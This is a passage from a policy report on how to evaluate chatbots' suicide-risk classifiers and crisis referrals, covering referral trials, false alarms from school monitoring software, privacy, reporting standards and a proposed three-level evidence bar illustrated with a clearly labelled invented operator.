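The two results differ mainly in what counts as a referral. Nepal and colleagues counted any suggestion to contact another person or service. Rein and colleagues scored specific steps chosen for each conversation, and only in the chatbot's last reply, so a hotline number given earlier didn't count. Of the conversations with a missing step, 18% had no route to human help in the last reply and 5.5% had none in any reply. These are about 6% and 2% of the conversations in which the model recognised the crisis.

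Models usually fail by giving incomplete help, and they rarely give none at all. The typical model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising a crisis and 70.3% of those for pointing to resources, but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. Rein and colleagues acknowledge that they have only weak evidence that their overall score matches clinicians' overall judgment of whether a reply was adequate. The study also doesn't show what happens to real users.

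### Whether users follow a referral

The closest thing to a trial of a chatbot's crisis referral took place on Koko, an app where users support each other and a bot guides them. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris (a co-founder of Koko) and Nock studied 1,580 users whose posts Koko's software had classified as a possible crisis.

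All of these users saw a list of crisis services. One group was also asked how likely they were to use the list, and only 21.8% answered "very likely". Those who were less sure could pick a reason for their doubt and read a short reply to it. For example, users who feared that a call would bring the police read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

About 11 hours later, users in the group with the extra messages were 23% more likely to report having used a crisis service. But only 41% of users answered the follow-up questions, and the researchers relied on their answers. Both groups saw the list, so the trial can't show whether the list itself helped.

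Koko's data also show that a flag can be correct about a text but wrong about its author. Trained people's labels for the posts matched 90% of the software's flags, but only 65.5% of flagged users said they were in a crisis when the app asked them. The rest said that the software had misread them or that they had written about someone else. Some of them may have been hiding a crisis, since about 41% of those who said the software had misread them later reported using a crisis service.

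A similar message failed on the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. About 70% of the people who take its self-test for suicidal thoughts score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues randomly assigned 1,222 people who had severe scores and little wish to contact the helpline. One group read a message tailored to their reason for not wanting to talk, and the other read general advice.

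At the end, 33.1% of the first group clicked a button to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the second. The tailored message did make people say they were more likely to contact the helpline later, so it would have looked successful if the study had measured only intentions.

In both groups, the share who clicked was far above the usual 10%. A direct button may have raised the rate, but these people had also volunteered for a study and stayed to the end, so the comparison proves little. Because the helpline is anonymous, researchers also couldn't find out whether those who clicked went on to talk to a counsellor.

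ChatGPT can alert a trusted contact about a flagged user only if the user has already named one. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that setting up the feature may be difficult for someone in crisis. A company should therefore report how many of its flagged users had named a contact.

### False alarms in schools

Schools have used software for years to look for signs of danger in pupils' writing, so they provide the best evidence of the effects of false alarms in real use. Gaggle, one of the main products, scans what pupils write and store in their school accounts, and its staff review alerts before passing them on.

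In 2025, the Associated Press analysed records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle had sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 alerts came from homework. The alerts covered violence, nudity and drugs as well as self-harm, so these figures don't show the PPV for suicide risk.

The same news agency reported that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Some of those may have prevented a suicide, but without knowing how the pupils fared, nobody can say how many did or how many children went through a frightening examination for nothing. Police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke that the software had flagged, and she spent a night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school hadn't used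 the product as intended.

School staff credit software that flags pupils at risk with warning them about suicidal pupils whom nobody else had noticed. These reports are plausible, but they have no comparison group. Researchers at RAND, a research institute, looked for evidence in 2023 and found little on either benefits or harms.

A chatbot's false alarm usually leads to a banner, which is much milder than being called to the head teacher's office. The school cases are a better guide to what could go wrong when a company alerts parents or the police. They also show that human review doesn't prevent every false alarm, because people had already reviewed Gaggle's alerts.

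### Police, parents and users who go quiet

Fear of the police or hospital affects far more people than the police ever visit. Jaroszewski and colleagues cite a survey in which 40% of suicidal callers to crisis lines named fear of hospitalisation as a barrier to getting help. If a chatbot company sent police to even a few users' homes, many others might hear of it and keep quiet. Some of the harm would fall on people the classifier never flagged, who aren't counted in its PPV.

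Even a correct alert could put a teenager in more danger if the parent who receives it isn't safe to tell. Among Koko users who confirmed a crisis, about 3% named abuse as their main problem. The study doesn't record who the abuser was, and it would have counted a teenager with suicidal thoughts and a violent father only under whichever problem the teenager named first. A company that sends these alerts needs to find out what happened afterwards from some of the teenagers, as well as from parents who were grateful for the alert.

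Users may also stop confiding in a chatbot if it can alert others. About 11% of the people in the Dutch trial said they avoided the helpline because they feared others would find out. If someone confides only in a chatbot, as Sophie Rottenberg did, an alert might be the only way for anyone else to learn of the danger, but knowing that alerts exist might also stop that person from confiding at all. Counting the alerts sent doesn't measure either effect.

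Every flag also records a guess about someone's mental health. On a general chatbot, most of those guesses may be wrong, and storing them can harm users. Such records can also leak. A school district in Vancouver, Washington, accidentally gave The Seattle Times and the Associated Press almost 3,500 unredacted documents that Gaggle had flagged, including pupils' writing about depression and suicide. A company can limit this harm by deleting unconfirmed flags quickly, but it then has less data for measuring errors.

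### Does a cheap banner need a trial?

A company could argue that a helpline banner needs no trial. The banner costs almost nothing, users can close it, and saving one life in a million views would make it worthwhile. Nobody demands that newspapers run a randomised trial before printing a helpline number under an article about suicide. If the banner works, people could also die while the company waits for proof.

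But a referral can interrupt a conversation that was helping. On Koko, one of the most common reasons for not using the crisis services was that people "just want to chat". One Ash user thanked the chatbot for talking them out of an urge to self-harm. A hotline number might have helped that user, or they might have taken it as a sign to stop talking.

The argument that referrals have a low cost and place little burden on users is good when the referral is a banner above a conversation that carries on as before, because the user still has a choice. It is poor when the chatbot answers every message with a hotline number and doesn't offer to keep talking, because that in effect ends the conversation.

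If a banner is easy to show, a company can justify showing it before anyone has tested it, but not leaving it untested forever. Comparing two versions is easy too. Companies routinely show different versions of a page to different users to see which one keeps them longer, and Koko ran its whole trial with the tool it already used for such comparisons. Without a comparison, the company will never learn whether a better banner exists.

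### Trials a company could run

California requires chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts, so a company there can't withhold referrals from half of them. It can randomise what the law leaves open, such as the wording of the banner, whether the chatbot asks what is stopping the user from calling, or whether a follow-up message arrives the next day.

To find out how many users such a trial needs, statisticians often use a rule of thumb:

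users per group = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average share of users with the outcome and d is the difference the trial should be able to detect. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% in the share who contact a helpline requires about 6,600 flagged users in each group, and a large service could find them within days.

Suicide attempts are much harder to study. Suppose 4% of flagged users would attempt suicide within a year, a fifth of them use the banner, and it prevents a tenth of the attempts among those who do. The rate would fall only to 3.92%, and a trial would need about 950,000 users in each group to detect that difference. The company would also have to find out who attempted suicide, which a chatbot provider usually can't do. Helpline contact is therefore a sensible main outcome for a trial of banners. An alert to the police or a parent can do more harm, so a company should track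 what happens to the people involved, even in a smaller group.

A company can also randomise the threshold. It could show a banner to everyone who scores above 0.8 and to a random half of the users between 0.5 and 0.8, where only 14% of the invented classifier's flags were right. The company would learn what the banner does for uncertain cases without withholding it from anyone with a strong signal. Where the law requires a referral, the chatbot would have to include it in its replies to both groups.

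If a feature can't easily differ between users, such as a new team of reviewers, the company can stagger the launch by country, choosing at random which countries get it first. It can then compare countries with and without the feature in the same month. This guards against the weakness of ED-SAFE, in which every hospital moved from usual care to the intervention over the same few years. The method works poorly with few countries, or if the company replaces the chatbot's model halfway through.

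Whichever design it chooses, the company has to count everyone it assigned, including users who closed the banner at once. Comparing only users who clicked with those who didn't would be misleading, because people who are ready to seek help may do better anyway. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the plan for the trial of online outreach, is a useful model. Its researchers identified patients from health records, automatically assigned all of them to usual care or to an offer of help, and compared the full groups, including people who didn't accept the offer.

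The classifier should also run the same way in every group, with only the response changed. Otherwise the company will compare different kinds of users. The company should record whether users kept talking, whether they came back and whether they contacted a helpline. Fewer messages about suicide after a banner could mean that users feel better or that they have learned to hide suicidal thoughts. Asking a random sample of each group how they are a week later would help distinguish these explanations, if enough of them answer. The company could count calls without identifying anyone by giving each group its own link to the helpline and asking the helpline for the total from each link.

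## What a defensible body of evidence would contain

Health researchers have published detailed standards for studies of tests and prediction models, and a chatbot company could adopt most of them now. Some of these standards cover reporting, and a company could follow every one of those while disclosing that its classifier misses half of all true cases. Approval rules, which determine whether a company may use a product, need a pass mark or someone with the authority to judge.

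### Reporting standards

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) contains the checklist that best fits a risk classifier. It extends an older 30-item checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. The additions cover data preparation, validation and fairness, according to *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Predict and Manage Complications in Patients With Multimorbidity*.

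The plan for the guideline, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, describes studies in which people with and without a condition take the test and also receive the reference standard within a defined time. A chatbot company would therefore have to report how it chose its conversations or users, who labelled them, and how long after a conversation anyone interviewed the user. Suicidal thoughts come and go, so if the interview takes place a week later, a correct flag can look like a false alarm.

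The same plan refers researchers to another checklist, TRIPOD+AI, if their software estimates each person's probability of developing a condition. A classifier that estimates a user has a 4% chance of attempting suicide this year therefore belongs under TRIPOD+AI, while STARD-AI covers classifiers that detect what a user is expressing now.

The TRIPOD+AI reporting checklist has 27 items, one of which asks researchers to justify the size of their study. One research team's completed form, *TRIPOD+AI Checklist*, marks that item "Partially reported". The team did nothing wrong by admitting this, since the form only records what a paper discloses. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a way to score how completely a study reports its methods. A high score would make a company's results easier to judge, whether or not they were good.

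### Tools for judging bias

Other tools help readers decide how far to trust a study's results. The current one for diagnostic tests is *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the widely used QUADAS-2 in February 2026. Reviewers first describe the ideal trial of the test, then look for bias in four areas: the participants, the test under study, the condition it should detect, and the analysis.

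The ideal trial of a classifier meant to find people at risk would take a random sample of all the chatbot's users. The classifier would score their conversations at its usual threshold. Within a day or two, a clinician who couldn't see the scores would interview everyone in the sample, and the analysis would include them all. No company could carry this out in full, because many users would decline. But describing the ideal first makes it easier to see where a real study departs from it, such as by interviewing only flagged users.

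QUADAS-3 also has reviewers rate each accuracy estimate separately instead of giving the whole study one grade. One grade for the Ash audit would either underrate its estimate of the LLM judge's sensitivity, which comes from a blinded random sample, or overrate its end-to-end failure rate, which depends on what the judge marked.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is written for AI companies and policy organisations as well as researchers. It has 16 questions about how developers built a prediction model and 18 about how they evaluated it. One fault it covers is *data leakage*, in which information from the development data gets into the test and makes the results look too good. Leakage would be easy to overlook in chat logs. If one user's messages appear in both the development and test data, a classifier can score well by recognising that user's way of writing.

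*Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* explains that a high risk of bias in any one area makes the tool's overall rating high, so excellent statistics can't make up for bad labels. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, a systematic review that used PROBAST+AI, found a high overall risk of bias in at least five studies. All five had failed on the choice of participants and data. Most company test sets would probably fail there too, because they consist of prompts somebody wrote rather than conversations users had.

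### How regulators define a vague standard

The makers of many kinds of medical software need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell it, and what they have to prove depends on the intended use they state. General chatbots usually don't need this permission because their providers don't market them for diagnosing or treating illness. In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the agency had yet authorised. The committee can only advise, so the meeting set no standard for chatbot companies to meet.

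Two features of the FDA's approach would still be useful. The agency ties the evidence to the stated use, which stops a maker from proving a small claim and advertising a big one. It can also approve planned software updates in advance if the maker specifies how it will test each of them.

British law requires age checks on pornography sites to be "highly effective", a phrase much like "evidence-based". The communications regulator, Ofcom, said that to meet this standard a method has to be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. For a risk classifier, these criteria would mean low error rates in a controlled test, similar results with slang and evasive users, the same answer when given the same text twice, and performance that isn't much weaker for some groups than for others. Ofcom set no minimum percentage for any of these criteria.

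Colorado's August draft takes the same approach to age checks, in more detail. The Colorado Department of Law lists methods it would accept, including any that meet the international standard ISO/IEC 27566. The draft also bars companies from relying only on users' stated ages and from concluding that a user is an adult when a check is inconclusive.

That last rule is worth copying because a classifier that nobody has tested in Bengali will leave most Bengali conversations unflagged. The company shouldn't take the lack of flags as a sign that those users are well.

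Another part of the age rule would transfer badly to suicide detection. It requires tests to show accuracy in line with industry rates, which makes sense when there are published rates to compare against. None of the large chatbot companies publishes a sensitivity for its risk classifier, so there is no industry rate, and a company could meet the requirement with almost any result.

### A bar with three levels

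The standard proposed below combines the methods from the earlier sections. No regulator or standards body has adopted it, and its numbers are judgements that a regulator could reasonably change. The evidence required depends on the action a flag triggers and on what the company claims in public.

| | Level 1: recognises explicit statements | Level 2: identifies users at risk | Level 3: reduces harm |
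|---|---|---|---|
| What it permits | crisis banner | human review, alerts to others | any claim of benefit |
| Unit of analysis | conversation | user over a month | user assigned to a version |
| Reference standard | two clinicians read the transcript without seeing flags, a third settles disagreements | structured interview within three days, by a clinician who can't see flags | an outcome named in advance, such as contact with a helpline |
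| Sample | random live conversations | random flagged and unflagged users | everyone randomly assigned |
| Minimum number | 100 true cases | 100 users confirmed to be at risk | set by a sample-size calculation |
| Interval to report | 95% lower limit for sensitivity and PPV | the same, plus best and worst cases for users who declined | 95% interval for the difference between groups |
| Pass mark | sensitivity of at least 90%, PPV above the declared minimum | PPV above the declared minimum | interval excludes no effect |
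| Subgroups | language, age group, severity, length of conversation | language, age group | age group, wrongly flagged users |
| Evaluator | company, with outside clinicians as raters | outside evaluator who holds the labels | outside researchers who publish their plan first |
| Repeat the test | after a change to the classifier, threshold or chatbot, and every year | the same, and after a change to the reviewers' rules | after a change to the intervention |

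In the first two columns, the pass marks apply to the lower limit, not the estimate. With 100 true cases, a classifier passes Level 1 if it misses no more than four. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 97% would pass about four times in five, and one with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass about one time in 40. Finding 100 cases takes about 10,000 randomly sampled conversations at a base rate of 1% and about 67,000 at 0.15%.

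The 90% pass mark applies only to plain statements, such as a user writing that he wants to kill himself. Even sceptics such as Hanson think language models handle these cases well, so software that misses more than one in ten of them is failing at the easiest part of the task. Clinicians disagree too much about how to label passive and indirect statements for a fixed pass mark to mean much there, but the company still has to publish the software's sensitivity for them.

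The declared minimum is the lowest chance that justifies acting under the earlier net-benefit calculation, such as 1% for a banner or 20% for a message to a parent. The company has to declare it before seeing the results. Otherwise, it could pass Level 1 by lowering the threshold until nearly every distressed user got a banner.

Level 2 has no minimum sensitivity because an alert that is usually right can be worth sending even if most people at risk never trigger one. Low sensitivity should still restrict what the company says. A company that tells the public it "identifies users at risk" should have a lower limit for sensitivity above 50%, because most people would take those words to mean that it finds most of them. Otherwise it should state the share it finds.

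Many users will decline the interview, and those who accept may differ from the rest. In the Koko trial, only 41% answered the follow-up questions. Meeting the bar therefore requires calculating the PPV twice, first assuming that everyone who declined was at risk and then assuming that nobody was. An alert passes only if its PPV is high enough under the second assumption too.

A subgroup with fewer than 30 true cases counts as untested. Even if the classifier caught all 30 of 30 cases, its true sensitivity in that subgroup could be as low as about 90%. Colorado's draft comes close to some of these requirements. It suggests that companies describe how they treat implicit signs and how they tell real danger from figures of speech, but a description doesn't provide the numbers required here.

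At Level 3, the claim has to match the outcome the trial measured. A trial that measured helpline contact can support the claim that a banner leads more people to contact a helpline, but not that it prevents suicides, which few companies could ever test.

### An invented operator's file

Suppose a companion app has 400,000 monthly users and handled 24 million conversations last year. It shows a banner when its risk classifier raises a flag, and its reviewers can alert a contact the user has named. A regulator asks for evidence that the classifier works and receives a file with eight items.

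The first piece of evidence is a benchmark of 2,000 written prompts, half of them about suicide, on which the classifier has an F1 of 0.96. The benchmark is useful for checking updates, but a balanced set of written prompts is weak evidence of how many real cases the classifier finds, and almost no evidence of how many of its flags are false.

The next item is a letter from five clinicians who reviewed the crisis protocol. Clinicians can improve the definitions and the wording of the banner, and a company that didn't consult any would probably make avoidable mistakes. But clinicians can't tell from a protocol how often the software follows it.

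The third item is a statement that the classifier is "based on the C-SSRS". This means the developers used the questionnaire's five levels to write labelling instructions. That was a good choice, but the questionnaire's published accuracy doesn't apply to the classifier.

The company also reports 480,000 crisis referrals last year, or 2% of conversations. Like the counts in California's annual reports, this figure is almost no evidence that the classifier is accurate.

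The four items in the file so far include no error rate from real use, though they would impress many readers. All four could be true of a classifier that misses most of the cases it should flag.

The fifth item is stronger. Outside clinicians read 12,000 random conversations without seeing the flags:

| | Conversations | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statements | 110 | 106 | 96% |
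| Passive or indirect statements | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| Neither | 11,850 | 112 | 0.9% |

For explicit statements, the lower limit for sensitivity is 92%, so the classifier passes that part of Level 1. Of its 240 flags, 128 were correct. That is a PPV of 53%, far higher than is needed to show a banner.

Sensitivity drops to 85%, with a lower limit of about 80%, when passive statements are included. California's law refers to "suicidal ideation", which normally includes passive thoughts. A company that told the state its method finds suicidal ideation 96% of the time would be overstating its sensitivity, because the 96% figure excludes passive statements. The 22 missed conversations in the sample correspond to about 44,000 over the whole year.

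Eight of the 110 explicit cases were in Spanish. The classifier caught all eight, but its true sensitivity in Spanish could be as low as 69%, so the company can't claim to have tested the classifier in Spanish. The company also replaced the chatbot's model two months after taking the sample. The Level 1 result applies to the old model, so the company has to repeat the test for the new one.

Item six concerns alerts. In one month, reviewers approved alerts about 1,000 users. Outside researchers invited 300 of these users to a clinical interview, along with 2,000 randomly chosen users who had triggered no alert:

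| | Invited | Interviewed | At risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approved an alert | 300 | 180 | 108 |
| No alert | 2,000 | 800 | 8 |

Among the users who accepted the interview, 60% of alerts were right. If nobody who declined was at risk, the figure would be 36%, with a lower limit of about 31%. That is still above the 20% minimum the company had declared, so it may send the alerts, but it may not advertise that they are usually right, because the true figure could be below half.

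In the second row of the table, one per cent of 399,000 users is about 4,000 people at risk whom the system didn't act on, compared with about 600 whom it did. The estimated sensitivity is 13%, with an interval from roughly 7% to 26%. The claim that the system identifies users at risk fails badly, even though its alerts are justified.

In the seventh item, the company reports that users wrote 40% fewer messages about suicide in the week after they saw a banner, and presents this as proof that the banner helps. Without a comparison group, regression to the mean could explain the whole drop, so the figure isn't evidence that the banner helps.

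The last item is a randomised test of two banner wordings, with 7,000 flagged users in each group. The share who opened the helpline page was 20.0% with the old wording and 22.4% with the new one, a difference of 2.4 percentage points (interval about 1 to 4).

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| recognises explicit statements in English | passes for the old chatbot model, test due for the new one |
| recognises explicit statements in Spanish | untested |
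| recognises suicidal ideation | fails |
| alerts are reliable enough to send | passes |
| identifies users at risk | fails |
| the new wording leads more users to open the helpline page | passes if outside researchers ran the test |
| keeps users safe | no evidence |

This operator has tested its classifier more thoroughly than any of the large companies has shown in public, but its evidence still doesn't support several of the claims it would most like to make. It can keep the service running, with its banner and alerts, but it has to describe them more modestly.

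### What a small operator can afford

Reading 12,000 conversations twice, at five minutes each, takes 2,000 hours. Assuming clinicians charge $100 an hour, the test costs $200,000, or 50 cents for each of the app's monthly users. A company with 4,000 monthly users would need just as many readings, because the precision of the result depends on how many true cases the clinicians find and hardly at all on the number of users.

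Start-ups have raised this objection to audits in general. *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the state's bill on chatbots and children, records the American Innovators Network's complaint that the bill's costs fall disproportionately on start-ups. In Colorado, Crenshaw objected that the state had published no figures on what its rules would cost businesses. The complaint is fair, and a state could begin to answer it with a sum like the one above.

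Colorado's draft sorts companies into five tiers by monthly users, with the lowest for those below 500,000. A state could use such tiers to give small companies more time or a cheaper way to comply. It shouldn't accept a sample of 500 conversations from them, because that would contain only about five true cases, too few to show whether the classifier works.

A shared test is a better option. Five small companies that license the same classifier and use the same threshold could each supply 2,400 conversations. But pooling can hide a weak result at one company. With about 22 explicit cases from each, the classifier could miss five at one company and none at the other four, and the group would still pass. The companies should therefore publish each service's counts next to the total, and any company whose service has an unusually high number of misses should have to collect a larger sample.

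Pooling would help large companies too. If several sampled a less common language separately and combined their results, they could reach 30 true cases much sooner. But a pooled set can't give the PPV for any one service, because base rates differ between services.

Small companies can also save money by showing only a banner, since they then don't need the Level 2 interviews, the most difficult part of the bar. But the law may not allow this. In the version of SB 1119 that the committee analysed in July, a company has to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if a child's account shows a substantial risk of harm. The state would then require the action that needs better evidence without requiring proof that the alerts are correct. If lawmakers want such alerts from every operator, they should pay for the shared test or arrange one.

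A company doesn't need a different file for every state. Under Colorado's draft, it can submit a report written for another jurisdiction if the report is reasonably similar, with an appendix for whatever is missing.

### Strangers reading private conversations

To meet this standard, people would have to read thousands of conversations, almost all from users in no danger. Many users would object if they knew, and some would stop confiding in the chatbot.

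A company can limit the intrusion by having auditors read transcripts on its own machines, with no means of copying them, and take away only the labels and counts. Each conversation needs a random number in place of the user's name, and the company can delete the record that matches numbers to names once clinicians have finished. Until then, somebody must be able to use that record, because the auditors need an agreed way to get help to anyone they find to be in immediate danger.

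Asking users for consent is more respectful, but it makes the sample less representative. A compromise is to ask all users in advance, publish how many agreed, and compare the classifier's flag rates for those who agreed and those who refused. If it flags 2% of conversations from users who agreed and 4% from those who refused, the second group probably has a higher share of true cases, and the company should say that its result may not apply to them.

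Deletion rules could make the test impractical for the youngest users. The July version of SB 1119 sets children's accounts by default to a mode in which the company permanently deletes conversations within 48 hours. Clinicians would have to read a sample within two days, or the company would have to rely on conversations from families who chose longer storage. Those parents may be the ones who already watch their children's accounts most closely. Colorado's draft is more practical because its privacy settings for minors don't require a company to delete data it needs for a short time to meet a legal or safety duty, which could reasonably include testing the classifier.

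In the July version of California's plan, independent auditors examine companies every year and send confidential reports to the attorney general, who may share them with researchers under confidentiality agreements. Other researchers can apply for anonymised, aggregated audit data. These restrictions protect users well, but privacy is no reason to withhold the error table's counts from the public along with the rest of the audit report.

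### Fixed numbers and gaming

A company that has to reach 90% will look for the easiest way to do it. The random sample stops the company from choosing easy test conversations, and the minimum PPV limits how far it can lower the threshold, but it can still game the result in other ways.

A company could run the test repeatedly and publish only the best result. A classifier with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% has about a 2.4% chance of passing on 100 true cases. Over ten attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 21%. To prevent this, a company should register every test with the auditor before clinicians start reading and report every result.

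A company that decides what counts as an "explicit statement" can narrow the definition to exclude whatever its classifier tends to miss. Companies should therefore use the same written definition, with examples of borderline cases, and the clinicians should apply it without advice from the developers.

Developers can also train a classifier on last year's test conversations. They will want to, because the cases it missed are the most useful training data the company has, and users benefit if they do. Developers should therefore get the old sample, and the next test should use a new one. If several companies share a test set, part of it should likewise be replaced each year and never shown to any developer.

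The harder objection is that companies will neglect whatever has no pass mark. Engineers who need 90% on explicit statements may stop working on passive ones once they reach it, although users who make passive statements may need help just as much. Publishing the lower score on these statements gives companies some incentive to improve it. A regulator could add a pass mark for passive statements later, once clinicians have shown they can agree on the labels.

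Ofcom's approach, which sets no numbers, lets a regulator respond to tricks that nobody foresaw, but a company can't know in advance whether it complies, and the outcome depends on how much time and expertise the regulator has. Age checks have a large industry that sells and tests products, but for suicide detection, a state official would be comparing files in which every company had chosen its own metrics. If a state adopts only one part of the standard, it should require a minimum amount of evidence, such as 100 true cases from a random sample, because that is much harder to game than a minimum score.

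### Acting before the evidence is complete

Two full-time clinicians would need about seven months to read the sample for Level 1. If a state banned untested classifiers until then, most companies would have to switch off a classifier that probably helps a little. Users who could have seen a helpline number would not, and some might die.

Provisional approval avoids this. A state could let a company show a banner at once, based on results from a benchmark and simulated conversations, but the permission would lapse if the company did not complete the Level 1 test within a year. Software updates should not restart the deadline, because providers update so often that they could then remain provisional forever. Until the next yearly test, a smaller sample with about 30 true cases would be enough to reveal a serious failure in an update.

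The same leniency would be wrong for alerts to parents, contacts or the police, since a false alert can do lasting harm. A company could introduce these alerts for a small random share of users and interview those users before expanding them. That way it would collect the Level 2 evidence during the launch, and fewer people would be harmed if most of the alerts turned out to be wrong.

Crenshaw's requests fit this plan. The Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado for staged deadlines and for a chance to correct violations before the state penalises them. Staged deadlines are sensible, starting with the Level 1 test. A chance to correct makes sense for a company that tested its classifier, found it too weak and reported the result, because punishing that company would discourage others from testing. It makes less sense for a company that has never tested anything.

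States may have more time to decide than they want. The July version of SB 1119 gives California's attorney general until January 2028 to write the audit regulations. Audits begin 180 days after that, so the first could come as late as the end of June 2028. In the meantime, a company can draw a random sample of its own conversations and hire two clinicians without anyone's permission.
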